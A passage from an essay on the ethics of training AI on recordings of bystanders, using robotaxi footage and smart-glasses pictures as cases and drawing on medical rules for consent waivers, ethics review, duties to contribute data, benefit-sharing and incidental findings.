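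CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, tells its researchers that the American condition for a waiver is that they could not practicably do the *research* without one, so showing that consent is hard to get isn't enough. In the glasses case, Meta has no practicable way to ask the woman at the next table for consent, but it can leave her out and still train the assistant to translate menus.

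Similar projects can also show whether research is practicable with consent. In NICE-SUGAR, a trial of blood sugar control in intensive care, all 17 Canadian sites got consent before enrolling patients, while sites in Australia and New Zealand got it afterwards. The Canadian example makes it harder to argue that no such trial could get consent first. Similarly, a robotics company can hardly claim that it has to film flatmates without their knowledge when others have collected thousands of hours of household video with written consent.

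Whether researchers can ask for consent also depends on when the data are collected. Researchers who want to use thirty-year-old hospital records may find that the patients have moved or died. CHOP requires a thorough justification for a waiver when researchers will collect the data in future, because they would then be able to ask. Nearly all recordings from smart glasses are of this kind. When the glasses take the picture, the woman is sitting a couple of metres from a man who could speak to her. Asking is impracticable only for Meta, which designed a product that sends her picture to the company without giving the man or the woman a reason to discuss it.

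A developer shouldn't get a waiver because of an obstacle it created. Laurijssen and colleagues think researchers have a moral responsibility to set up their work so that they can ask for consent, even when this is hard. They also warn that if committees accept impracticability too easily, researchers may design studies in which asking is infeasible, for instance to save money. Siriwardana and colleagues quote another article of the Canadian policy, which sets the condition that requiring prior consent would make the research impossible or impracticable "given the research design." Read generously, this wording would let a company choose a design that prevents it from asking, then use that design to justify a waiver.

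A fairer test would be whether a reasonable designer, starting from scratch, could have made it possible to ask people for consent. Robotaxi designers could not. A car that stopped to explain AI training and ask for consent from everyone at a crossing would block the road, and no other design solves this as long as the car has to see pedestrians. Asking is partly possible with the glasses. Meta could keep pictures out of training by default and add a button that wearers press once the people nearby have agreed. It would then get far fewer pictures of strangers, and most of the pictures it did get would show wearers' friends and family, but it could pay people to appear in the other pictures it needs.

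Canada's Bill C-11, which the government introduced in 2020, took the opposite approach. It would have let companies use personal information without consent for certain business activities, including those where consent was "impracticable" because the company had no direct relationship with the person. Bystanders by definition have no such relationship, so the exception could have covered all of them. The law firm Cassels reports that the exception drew heavy criticism. The bill died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, according to the Library of Parliament. Mondaq's *Privacy Reform Redux* describes the exceptions in the bill that followed as narrower.

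### The two cases, condition by condition

The table applies the five American conditions and the CIOMS condition on social value to both cases. It assumes the developer wants to keep ordinary, unblurred recordings, have people label them, and train on them.

| Condition | Robotaxi case | Glasses case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Depends on how long the company keeps footage and who can search it | Probably passes in cafés; fails in bedrooms |
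| Impracticable without a waiver | Passes | Fails for menus; doubtful for crowded rooms, which the company could stage |
| Impracticable without identifiable data | Fails for detecting pedestrians; may pass for predicting their movements | Fails for most tasks |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Passes for training; fails if the company also looks for vendors | Doubtful in cafés; fails in bedrooms |
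| Information afterwards | Passes if the company publishes it | Hard to meet for strangers; easy for people who live with the wearer |
| Important social value | Passes | Depends on the capability |

The robotaxi developer could easily fix its main failure by blurring faces. Blurring barely affects a pedestrian detector, so the company has no good reason to train one on recognisable people. It has to record faces before it can blur them, but a committee could waive consent for that short step if the company deletes the originals within, say, a day and sends only blurred copies to labellers. The committee could also allow a separate set of short clips, with synthetic heads in place of real ones, for predicting what pedestrians will do.

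Whether the robotaxi case poses minimal risk depends mostly on what else happens to the footage besides training. A picture of somebody crossing the road is harmless to almost everyone, but a searchable archive of a city's streets could show who visits a clinic every Tuesday, and the police could ask for it. A committee would want to know how long footage is kept, how many employees can search it and how the company responds to requests from the authorities. If the company wouldn't answer, the committee should refuse the waiver, because the regulation requires it to find that the risk is minimal before waiving consent.

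In the glasses case, a committee that looked only at the average risk might wrongly conclude that the risk was minimal for everyone. If, to use invented numbers, one picture in 100,000 showed somebody undressed and labellers looked at ten million pictures a year, they would see a hundred such pictures. The risk is also uneven, because a stranger who appears in one café picture faces almost none, while someone who lives with a wearer for years may face a great deal.

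The committee could instead consider a waiver for pictures taken in cafés and shops, but require consent from everyone in the household before Meta uses anything recorded at home. This would be practicable because, although Meta has no direct contact with the wearer's wife, it could send her a separate request through his account. Maloy and Bass make a similar point about a doctor who wants to enrol his own patients in a trial. He can't claim that asking them is impracticable, because he sees them anyway.

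To decide whether even that is enough, the committee would have to know how often Meta's software fails to recognise a bedroom or a bathroom. Meta could measure this by having a few trained employees check a random sample of pictures that passed its filters. They would have to do this before labellers saw the pictures. The employees would inevitably see some pictures that nobody should have seen, but a small check is better than learning about the failures from newspapers.

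### What counts as an adverse effect

The condition about rights and welfare is hard to apply. Every waiver takes away a person's chance to refuse. If that loss counted as an adverse effect on her rights, no study could meet the condition, so the condition must refer to something else. Siriwardana and colleagues note that it is unclear which rights are most relevant. The condition may mean that a waiver mustn't take away other protections, such as a patient's right to confidentiality or a tenant's legal right not to be filmed at home.

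On that reading, training on a picture from a café might pass, at least where the law lets people take photographs there. But the main reason for hesitating is that most people seem not to want this, and a committee that considered only legal rights would overlook it. The Australian condition addresses it directly. That condition would probably exclude uncropped pictures from the glasses, but not robotaxi footage unless better surveys showed that pedestrians object to it.

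The CIOMS guidelines on deception suggest another test. Researchers may mislead participants only if, among other things, they haven't withheld information that would lead a reasonable person to refuse. Meta hasn't actively deceived the woman at the next table, but she would be much more likely to object if she knew that a contractor might look at the picture and that Meta might train on it. If those facts would change a reasonable person's mind, Meta can't assume from her silence that she wouldn't object.

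### Opting out, and telling people afterwards

CIOMS asks research ethics committees to consider modified forms of consent before they waive it. For data collected in routine medical care, its guidelines call for an informed opt-out, in which researchers use the data unless the patient objects. Patients must know that the opt-out exists, get enough information, be told that they can withdraw their data, and have a genuine chance to object.

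A robotaxi company could come close to this by putting notices on its cars and giving pedestrians a way to have footage deleted. People who regularly walk in the city would eventually learn about this option, though a tourist might not. The weakest part would be letting people withdraw after training. The company could improve this by waiting a month before using any recording, so that most people who objected would do so in time. But during that month it would have to keep the originals, or some way of finding the right blurred clip.

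The woman in the café can't opt out in this way, and general publicity about smart glasses wouldn't help her much. She would have to work out who around her was wearing them, when they had used the assistant and which company had made each pair.

The requirement to inform people later runs into the same problem. Siriwardana and colleagues report that nine of the 14 sets of guidelines mention giving people relevant information after a study. This is easy in the dialysis trial because the patients keep coming back for treatment. Meta would first have to trace the woman in the café, and according to the Canadian policy, tracing people to contact them can itself raise privacy concerns. Public information is the best substitute, but for the glasses it would mostly tell people that they might be in the data and that the company can't find out whether they are.

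### Who decides

Someone other than the researcher must decide whether the conditions for a waiver are met. Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee must have at least five members, including at least one with no other connection to the institution. Members can't take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee isn't fully independent, since a university pays for the committee that reviews its own professors, but the voting members don't usually lose a bonus if a study starts late.

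A product team lacks that independence. It wants to release the feature, it knows how much the recordings would help, and it never meets the bystanders. Even an honest team may count a missed deadline as undue hardship, so if it decides for itself that asking for consent is "impracticable", it isn't granting a waiver in any useful sense.

Companies could set up their own review boards. In 2013, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested "consumer subject review boards" to vet companies' research on their customers. An internal board can see confidential designs, question engineers before they build anything and learn how the filters work. However, a board that exists to protect customers could easily overlook the woman in the glasses case and approve it after checking that the man had accepted the terms. It would need an explicit duty to consider people who aren't customers.

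Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that included outside experts. In 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools, after a majority of the board had opposed even a limited trial of such drones with the police. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had some influence in both cases, but in the second its influence came from embarrassing the company with a public resignation, which a board can do only once.

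Outside review would be stronger if the company had to obey the decision. A company could bind itself by contract, or a regulator could require approval before the company trains on recordings of bystanders. An ethics committee used to drug trials wouldn't necessarily be good at reviewing AI training. SACHRP told HHS in 2013 that committees struggle to decide whether and how to apply the criteria for a full waiver, and those committees were reviewing the medical and social research they know best. A committee on AI training would need someone who can check a claim such as "blurring would ruin the model" against test results.

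It would also need people who represent bystanders. A commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as reported by Applied Clinical Trials, proposed putting significant numbers of patients on committees that decide which medical research may go ahead without consent. Research with no negative effect on anything that matters to patients could proceed with public notice alone. A committee for robotaxis would similarly need several residents who walk, cycle or sell food on the streets where the cars drive, because one resident among eight engineers would have little effect.

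### Delay and capture

An outside committee could approve a procedure for using recordings instead of reviewing each batch. This would address developers' likely objection that outside review is too slow. A medical study may run for years, but a company may add recordings to its training data every day, which would make batch-by-batch review impractical. For a pedestrian detector, the committee could set rules for blurring, storage and labelling, then check a random sample every few months. The company would have to return only if it wanted to change the rules or train something else.

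Some delays would still be dangerous. If a car failed to recognise people in wheelchairs, the company shouldn't have to wait six weeks for a committee meeting before fixing it. For urgent safety problems, the committee could let the company use relevant footage at once and review the decision within a few days. If the committee then refused, the company would have to delete the footage, though it couldn't easily undo the training. The exception would therefore have to be narrow, and a menu translator probably wouldn't need it.

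A more serious objection is that reviewers may come to favour the company, especially if it pays them and can switch to others. Medical research already has commercial ethics committees that charge for reviewing studies. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had sent three of them a made-up study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it. A company that can choose its reviewer could therefore get approval even if most committees would reject its proposal.

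Several rules would make this harder. Companies could pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company could assign the reviewer. A company that had been refused would have to disclose the refusal in any later application. Committees could also publish their decisions and reasons. Siriwardana and colleagues report that some guidelines already suggest publishing waivers so that the community knows about research involving its members. Publishing decisions, like keeping a public register of models, would let outsiders object on bystanders' behalf.

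Companies would object to revealing their plans to competitors, and that objection would be reasonable for unreleased products. But a decision can describe how a company treats people without describing its model. For example, "Street footage, faces blurred within a day, used only to detect pedestrians" reveals very little to a competitor.

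## Can public benefit justify using strangers' data?

A waiver excuses researchers from asking people, but it doesn't imply that those people ought to have agreed. Some ethicists think people often should agree, because they have a duty to contribute to useful medical research. If a similar duty applied to recordings, the woman in the café would have less to complain about when Meta trained on her picture, since the company would only be taking what she should have been willing to give. But these ethicists were writing about medicine, and some of their assumptions about hospitals aren't true of a café.

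### Easy rescue

The philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and help, even if their clothes get muddy. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, apply this duty of easy rescue to medical records. They argue that people ought to do something if it is a small burden to them and a great benefit to others. The duty can also be collective. If people could together end a blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood, they all should. They conclude that researchers shouldn't need consent for valuable, minimal-risk studies of medical records.

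The argument works only if using people's data does them little harm. Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate very roughly that data breaches at US healthcare providers expose the records of 0.02% of the population a year, while road accidents injure 0.7%. They add that refusing to take part in research wouldn't keep a patient's record safe, because the hospital would still need it to treat her and a thief could still steal it.

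This last point doesn't apply to recordings. The glasses need the picture of the menu only until they have translated it, and a robotaxi needs to see a pedestrian only until it has passed her. If the company then keeps the recording only for training, that decision creates all the later risk of a leak or a police search.

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, thinks that Porsdam Mann and colleagues underestimate the harm even in medicine, because they count little besides breaches. Research can add to a group's stigma even if nobody leaks anything, and his example is a study of how much obese people cost the health system. Worries about privacy can also affect care, and in studies he cites, 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because of them. Street footage can harm food vendors in similar ways, so contributing to a pedestrian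 detector does people little harm only if the company limits what else anyone can do with the footage.

Ploug also objects that a duty to provide any large benefit with little sacrifice isn't a duty of rescue. The passer-by has to save the drowning child, but he doesn't have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in the pond, however much she would enjoy it. Translating a menu is more like buying the unicorn, while teaching a car not to run people over is much more like the rescue, provided that the cars hit fewer people than human drivers do.

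Sharing a medical record can help save lives indirectly, as donating blood does. This answers the objection in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (Müller, 2022) that sharing a record never rescues anybody, because a doctor does that later, perhaps with the help of an AI system that learned from the record.

A better objection is that a duty of rescue covers only what the rescue requires. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept this limit, since they want researchers to check whether existing data would be enough and whether the study needs sensitive data at all. Pedestrian detectors work about as well when trained on images with blurred faces, so the duty can't require a pedestrian to let the company use her face. Meta has even less claim to images of the woman in the café, because it can buy pictures of menus instead.

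### Who shares the benefit

Another argument appeals to fairness. Patients benefit from treatments that earlier volunteers helped to test, so a patient who refuses to take part in research seems to be a free rider. Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer (2009), in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, believe in a duty to take part but reject this argument for it. When neighbours split the cost of a speed hump, anyone who refuses to pay leaves the others with a larger bill, but a patient who joins a trial takes no burden off the people in earlier trials. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* defends the fairness argument because it is unjust to avoid contributing one's share towards a benefit, whether or not we call that free riding.

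The fairness argument is odder when applied to bystanders. The pedestrians in a company's existing footage didn't volunteer, so it isn't clear what anyone owes them in fairness. They might prefer that the company stop collecting such footage of other people.

Schaefer and colleagues base the duty on public goods instead. A public good, such as clean air, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically be prevented from using. Published medical knowledge fits this definition, even when a private company produces it. A company may hold a patent on a drug for some years, but doctors everywhere can learn from the trial whether the drug works.

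A robotaxi company can keep its pedestrian detector secret from rivals, so the detector isn't a public good, but some of its benefits are. A car that brakes reliably for pedestrians also brakes for those who would have refused to appear in the training data, and protecting one pedestrian doesn't leave others less protected. The company would produce a larger public good if it also published what it had learned, such as which kinds of pedestrians its detector tends to miss, so that other companies could improve their cars.

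Schaefer and colleagues think a person has to take part in research only if she gains more from research overall than she loses by taking part. Meta can restrict its assistant to people who have bought its glasses, and a woman photographed in a café gains nothing when the assistant translates someone else's menu. Her loss from appearing in one picture may be tiny, but it could still exceed a benefit of zero.

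Schaefer and colleagues don't think researchers may enforce the duty even where it exists, so they keep the requirement of informed consent. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she ought to lend him hers, but he still can't take them without asking. On this view, a pedestrian who had no good reason for refusing to help train a detector might be acting badly, but the company would still have to respect her refusal.

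In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), Faden, Kass and colleagues are more willing to do without individual consent. Such a system constantly studies the care it provides and uses the results to improve that care. Faden and colleagues think patients should contribute to this learning because they benefit from what the system learned from earlier patients. Paying fees or taxes isn't enough, because money can't replace information about patients. The duty to contribute would usually cover a review of de-identified records, but not a trial of a new device, which would still need consent. The system's duties to patients include telling them what it is studying and trying to reduce unjust inequalities.

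This argument works because the same people contribute and benefit. It therefore applies better to the man wearing the glasses than to the woman at the next table, who isn't part of the arrangement. His assistant can translate menus partly because it learned from other people's pictures, so Meta could argue that he should contribute his own. He may reply that he has already paid for the glasses, but Faden and colleagues wouldn't accept that answer.

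Pedestrians are somewhere in between. People who live in a city with robotaxis walk in front of them every day and benefit when the cars improve. But a hospital has to look after its patients, whereas a robotaxi company offers most pedestrians only safety from its own cars, and it can leave the city if business is bad.

### Who controls the data

In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018) base a proposal for ethics committees on the duty to participate. When researchers want to use public-sector health data, the committee would ask whether the research serves the public good instead of whether getting consent is impracticable.

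The proposal covers only public health systems, for three reasons. Their data cover most citizens, can answer questions that matter to the public, and exist partly because the public paid to collect them. Under its conditions, sponsors may not suppress results, and nobody may patent or commercialise them. Committees should publish the minutes of their decisions, including refusals, and the public should be able to search a list of approved studies.

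Both of our developers would fail, because they want to sell what they make. The rule against selling matters because citizens lose the chance to refuse and in exchange get research that everyone can use.

A company might argue that it deserves the same rights as a public health system because it paid for the cameras and the storage. Müller warns that arguments based on who paid to collect the data would give companies such as Google a claim to health data too. In the robotaxi case, the city could make a similar argument because it paid for the streets.

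A city could meet Ballantyne and Schaefer's conditions by recording its own junctions, blurring the faces, training a pedestrian detector and letting every carmaker use it for free. Ballantyne and Schaefer would want public debate first, and preferably legislation, because they consider a loss of public trust the greatest obstacle to their proposal.

### Four attempts to use data without asking

In 2013, NHS England launched care.data, a plan to copy patients' records from family doctors into a central database for research, health planning and some commercial uses. Patients could opt out, but many didn't know about the plan. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that a leaflet was meant to reach 99% of households, but less than a third of people in a BBC poll said they had received it. Both doctors and patients objected. In early 2014, newspapers reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied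 hospital records to a society of insurance actuaries, which made assurances about the new database harder to believe.

NHS England paused the programme in February 2014 and abandoned it in 2016. In the meantime, it emerged that the NHS hadn't acted on about 700,000 patients' objections to sharing their data. Müller writes that the affair led a significant number of patients to avoid seeking medical help. Patients can put pressure on a health service by staying away, at some risk to themselves. Pedestrians have less power over a robotaxi company because they can't stop using the street.

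The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, agreed in 2015 to give identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have a serious kidney injury. The app applied a standard NHS formula, so the records weren't used to train AI. *New Scientist* revealed the extent of the agreement in 2016. Critics objected that the records included details such as HIV status and past overdoses, and that most of the patients had no kidney problem. The hospitals argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was for their direct care.

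The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because it hadn't told patients enough about the use of their records to test the Streams app. She required changes but didn't impose a fine, and its hospitals kept using the app. A later claim for damages on behalf of the patients failed in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

Streams was closer to a rescue than most software is, since an untreated kidney injury can kill. That justified showing doctors the results of patients who might be in danger, but it was a poor reason to give a company 1.6 million records for testing. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by citing pedestrians' safety to justify sharing its whole archive when a few thousand blurred clips would be enough.

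The other two disputes are about blood samples. Hospitals in the United States prick the heels of almost all newborns to test a few drops of blood for rare, serious diseases. The test leaves the state laboratory with a card of dried blood. Texas began keeping these cards indefinitely in 2002 and let researchers use some of them without asking the parents. Five parents sued in 2009, objecting to the storage and research but not to the test. The state settled by agreeing to destroy more than five million cards. Reporters then discovered that the state had also given about 800 samples to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database for forensic work. Texas now needs parents' permission to keep the cards for research.

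Michigan put millions of its old cards into a research collection called the BioTrust. Since 2010, the state has asked parents for permission to use new cards in research, but some parents sued in 2018, objecting that it kept their children's blood without proper consent. In 2022, Michigan agreed to destroy about three million cards. A federal judge ruled against the state in 2023, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2025.

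Researchers in Texas lost their whole collection because no one had asked the parents for consent, although many would probably have agreed. But requiring consent can also ruin a collection. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that when Hamburg's cancer registry began to require it, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped. Hospitals can ask parents fairly easily because the parents are already there. The robotaxi case is closer to the Hamburg example, since requiring everyone's consent would leave very little footage.

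AI developers also have less to lose than Texas did if the public later objects. Texas had to burn or shred its cards, so researchers could no longer use them, but a company that deletes its recordings after training still has the model.

### What people accept, and from whom

Surveys show that people care a lot about whether medical data can identify them. *Giving something back*, a review of studies from the UK and Ireland, covers two surveys in which 67.5% and 91% of respondents expected researchers to ask before using identifiable records. In three surveys, between 49% and 84% were willing to share de-identified records or accepted their use without consent.

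People's attitudes also depend on the kind of information. In a survey described in *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing*, most respondents wanted researchers to ask before taking their medical history, but only 5% wanted to hear about the use of data on their sex, and 7% on their age. A pedestrian might similarly accept the use of her outline to train a detector but object to the use of her face.

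Support falls sharply when companies want the data. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* (Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 1,006 people in Germany, 79% of whom would donate their health data to medical research. Of those donors, 97% would let universities and public institutions use the data, but only 17% (13% of all respondents) would let industry use them. Richter and colleagues interpret the answers as support for donation without explicit consent. That goes too far, because respondents were asked about sharing data anonymously and free of charge, and the question didn't mention that nobody would ask them first.

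The same researchers also surveyed 7,430 Dutch patients, most of them over 60 and highly educated, on whether commercial organisations could use patients' data to develop products such as medicines, tools or apps.

| Answer from Dutch patients | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 29% |
| It depends on the institution or purpose | 42% |
| Don't know | 21% |
| No | 8% |

The Dutch patients and the Germans answered different questions, which may explain why the Dutch seem much friendlier to companies. The Germans chose who should get their data, so they were comparing companies with universities. The Dutch question mentioned medicines and allowed the answer "it depends".

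None of these surveys asked about pictures from streets or cafés. Medical records are more sensitive than a picture of someone eating lunch, so people might be more relaxed about the picture. But the surveys asked about curing diseases, and a company that wants to improve its menu translations is unlikely to get more goodwill than one that makes medicines. The results for de-identified data are more encouraging for the robotaxi company, especially if it works with a university or the city.

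People can also change their minds when they learn more. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review in which attitudes became more positive after researchers explained the benefits. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* reports on a citizens' jury, a group of ordinary people who hear evidence before they decide. The jury chose an "informed opt-out", which the woman in the café couldn't use.

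### Giving something back

If bystanders don't benefit much from the models, a regulator could make companies share the benefits. The simplest way is a levy. A city that charged robotaxis one cent per mile would collect $500,000 a year from a thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles, and it could spend the money on safer crossings.

Genetics offers some precedents for sharing profits. In 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, recommended that companies give 1% to 3% of their net profits to health care or humanitarian causes. The Cali Fund, which opened in 2025 under the UN's biodiversity convention, asks large companies that profit from genetic data on plants, animals and microbes to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Both schemes are voluntary, but a city could require companies to pay to use its streets.

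However, a council that pays for its crossings with a levy on robotaxis has a reason to want more of them and may hesitate to restrict what they record. Sending the money to a separate body that has no say over the footage would reduce this problem.

Companies could also give the public access to what they make, but publishing the recordings would let anyone search them for food vendors or an ex-wife. Publishing test results or letting other carmakers use the detector would be safer. Open access to a general assistant would benefit more people than a few safer crossings would, but it would also help anyone who wants to identify strangers.

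Some people would rather have information than money. One member of a German patient organisation told van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues that people who give up their data permanently should get something in return. The interviewee wanted to know which research projects had used the data, rather than be paid fifty euros per data set. A public register of models would give pedestrians similar information.

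The main objection to all these schemes is that they compensate the public rather than the person whose data was used. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking doesn't make up for it by donating to the local school. If Meta wrongs the woman in the café by keeping her picture, paying into a public fund doesn't restore her choice about whether it is kept, and she may never hear about the fund.

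Defenders of levies could reply that governments take people's money for public purposes without asking each taxpayer. Ploug thinks data are different because money reveals nothing about the person who paid it and can go towards almost anything, while a medical record is about a particular patient and contributes directly to a particular study. He therefore thinks the patient should decide whether to support that study. Müller, citing Ploug's work, adds that a government can pay back misused taxes but can't take back leaked information.

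This reasoning applies strongly to a picture of a recognisable person and hardly at all to a blurred figure in one frame of street footage. A levy therefore makes most sense in the robotaxi case, once the company has blurred the faces and restricted access to the archive. The main remaining complaint is that the company makes money from everybody's streets and gives little back, and a payment to the city is a reasonable answer to that. In the glasses case, a levy could become a way to buy from a government the permission that the people in the pictures never gave.

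Compensation is different because it goes to the person who was harmed. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a scheme for medical research in which victims of a privacy breach would have to show that it harmed them, but not that anyone was negligent. Taxpayers would fund the scheme because the whole population benefits from the research. For commercial AI training, the companies should pay instead. A food vendor whom the city fined after someone searched robotaxi footage could then claim compensation without proving which employee had been careless. The wife in the Nairobi workers' story could claim too, but only if she found out about the video, and the labeller who saw it had no way of telling her.

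## What should a developer do on finding something serious in a stranger's recording?

A labeller working through pictures from smart glasses might notice a man lying on the pavement, a child covered in bruises, or an odd-looking mole on a stranger's neck. Medical researchers call this an incidental finding, meaning something that may matter to a person and was discovered while looking for something else. They have argued for years about when to tell research participants about such findings. Their rules are a good starting point, but they assume the researchers know who the person is and how to reach them.

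### When researchers tell participants

*Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, begins with the cases of two women. One was a medical student who had a brain scan for a memory study. The researcher noticed a mass, and she credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. The other collapsed while running a marathon, and the team that treated her found a small brain tumour. She and her doctors decided to monitor it, and almost ten years later she was still doing so anxiously, although the tumour might never affect her health.

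The commission wants everyone who runs such tests to plan for the findings they can anticipate and to tell people beforehand that such findings are possible. Developers can anticipate many of them. After what the workers in Nairobi reported, a company that sells smart glasses has reason to expect that a labeller will see something alarming. But it can tell only the wearers beforehand, not the strangers they record.

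Researchers usually ask whether a finding is reliable, whether it is serious, whether anyone can do something about it, and whether the person wants to know. The first three tests appear in similar words in *GBA/GBN-position on the feedback of incidental findings in biobank-based research*, a statement on German hospital biobanks. Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues (2008), in *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, turned such tests into three categories:

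- If a condition is life-threatening, or is grave and treatable or avoidable, researchers should tell the participant unless she has chosen not to know.
- If it is serious and nobody can treat it, but she would probably consider the information important, they may tell her.
- If it is minor, or nobody can work out how important it is, they shouldn't tell her.

Before telling a participant about a serious finding in her scan, researchers should check that the scan is hers and that the equipment worked properly, and ask an expert to confirm the finding. They should also ask participants at the start which findings they would want to hear about. If a participant said she didn't want to know and the researchers then find something life-threatening but treatable, they may check whether she meant it, without revealing what they found.

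The woman in the café has never said whether she would want to know about a possible health problem, and asking her now would reveal that the developer may have found one. If a technology company phoned her with that question, she would be frightened whether she said yes or no.

*The Right to Know* criticises the emphasis on medical benefit and proposes that researchers report a finding if they can expect the participant to understand it, even if it is of no direct medical use to her. This respects participants who want to decide for themselves what matters. If companies applied the same rule to bystanders, they would contact strangers about many things, most of which the strangers would prefer the companies had not noticed.

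### What false alarms cost at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 people, planned to scan the brains, hearts and bodies of 100,000 of them. In *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*, Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of handling incidental findings in the first 1,000 people scanned.

In the first, the radiographers who ran the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, checked what they flagged. In the second, radiologists reviewed every participant's scans. If a radiologist considered a finding potentially serious, the researchers told the participant, then followed up to learn the diagnosis.

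| | Radiographers flag, radiologist checks | Radiologists review everything |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Final diagnosis serious | 5 | 21 |
| Final diagnosis not serious, or still uncertain | 13 | 158 |
| Serious conditions missed | At least 16 | Unknown |

The radiographers had flagged 66 people, so the radiologists' check spared 48 of them a worrying letter. But this method missed 16 of the 21 serious conditions that the full review found, including three lung tumours. The full review may have missed some too, since nobody followed up the participants whose scans looked normal.

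False alarms caused harm. Of the people whose finding turned out not to be serious, 133 had further medical assessment and 12 had an invasive procedure or an operation, compared with 11 of those with a serious diagnosis. Some participants reported effects on their emotional wellbeing, finances or work. One man who did have a serious condition, and faced a risk of dying in surgery, felt "mugged by medical technology".

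Even so, 142 of the 145 participants who answered were glad that UK Biobank had told them. This is weaker support for telling people than it looks, because someone who has spent weeks fearing cancer will be glad to learn that the finding was a harmless cyst. Only 37% thought researchers should always tell participants about such findings.

UK Biobank kept the radiographers' method. Gibson and colleagues estimated that a full review of all 100,000 people would find 2,100 serious conditions, compared with 500 under the radiographers' method, but would raise the number of false alarms from 1,300 to about 15,800. They argue that a missed condition leaves a participant no worse off than before, while a false alarm can harm someone who was well. That may not comfort a person with one of the lung tumours, but the participants had agreed to this, and UK Biobank had never offered them a health check.

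Labellers would probably do worse than the radiographers, who look at clear images of organs all day. A labeller may have no medical training and see half a stranger's face in bad light.

### Why anyone would owe a warning

The philosophers Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky base researchers' duties on what they call partial entrustment. *A Just Standard* explains that, in their view, participants become vulnerable when they let researchers collect confidential information and take samples from their bodies. In return, researchers take on some responsibility for participants' health, including what Richardson and Belsky call ancillary care, which is care beyond what the study requires.

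*Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* describes proposed limits to researchers' responsibility for a participant's health. Its scope depends on which aspects of her health she entrusted to them, so people running a malaria study needn't provide dental care. Its strength depends on five things: how badly she would fare without help, how far she depends on the researchers for it, how deep their relationship is, how much gratitude they owe her, and how much of a burden helping would be.

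The other basis is the duty of easy rescue, which everyone has towards everyone else. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) illustrates it with Singer's drowning child and an example from Jeremy Bentham, in which a man is about to carry a lighted candle into a room with gunpowder scattered on the floor, and somebody who knows about the gunpowder lets him go in. Nix concludes from such cases that the duty applies only if helping requires little sacrifice from the rescuer, hardly burdens the person in danger, and is almost certain to do her good.

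Both accounts often lead to the same conclusion about research participants, but they differ on bystanders, who entrusted nothing to anyone. If entrustment were the only basis for a duty, a robotics company would have to tell a paid participant about a dangerous-looking mole on her hand, but would not have to tell a visitor about a similar mole visible in the same video.

Oddly, the company would then owe the visitor less because it hadn't asked him. Someone who takes a car without permission has no less duty to look after it than someone who borrowed it. A defender of entrustment could reply that the company wronged the visitor by recording him, and should remedy that by deleting the recording, not by concerning itself with his skin. That seems right for most recordings, but it is much less convincing if the company has already seen that he is in danger and nobody else knows.

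Wolf and colleagues also appeal to reciprocity, the idea that participants should get something back for contributing to research. Pedestrians contribute to a detector too, even though nobody asked them. But each pedestrian contributes so little that reciprocity can hardly support a large duty to them.

The nearest parallel in medicine is a researcher who gets data from a biobank and never meets the donors. *Taking it to the bank* (Graham, Hallowell and colleagues, 2021) argues that such researchers have no duty to disclose what they find about individuals, because they have no relationship with them. The biobank may have this duty, depending on its relationship with the donors. A contractor's labeller is in much the same position as the researcher. Meta is in the position of the biobank, except that its only relationship is with the man wearing the glasses.

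That leaves the duty of rescue as the developer's reason to help the woman at the next table. Graham and colleagues point out that this duty is weaker when researchers would struggle to contact the person or when the information is old. Both problems are common with training data, which labellers may see weeks after the glasses or the car recorded it.

### Should a developer go looking?

The duty of rescue might require more than passing on what a labeller happens to see. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that researchers should sometimes search their data if they could easily prevent serious harm by doing so. Most supporters of ancillary care think it covers only what researchers find by chance.

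Most guidance is against a duty to search. The Presidential Commission rejects it for research, and Wolf and colleagues call it unrealistic, partly because researchers often lack the training to recognise what they would be looking for. Nix adds that even a correct finding may not help. In one study of people with a certain kind of brain cyst and no symptoms, 93 of 98 hadn't needed surgery after ten years.

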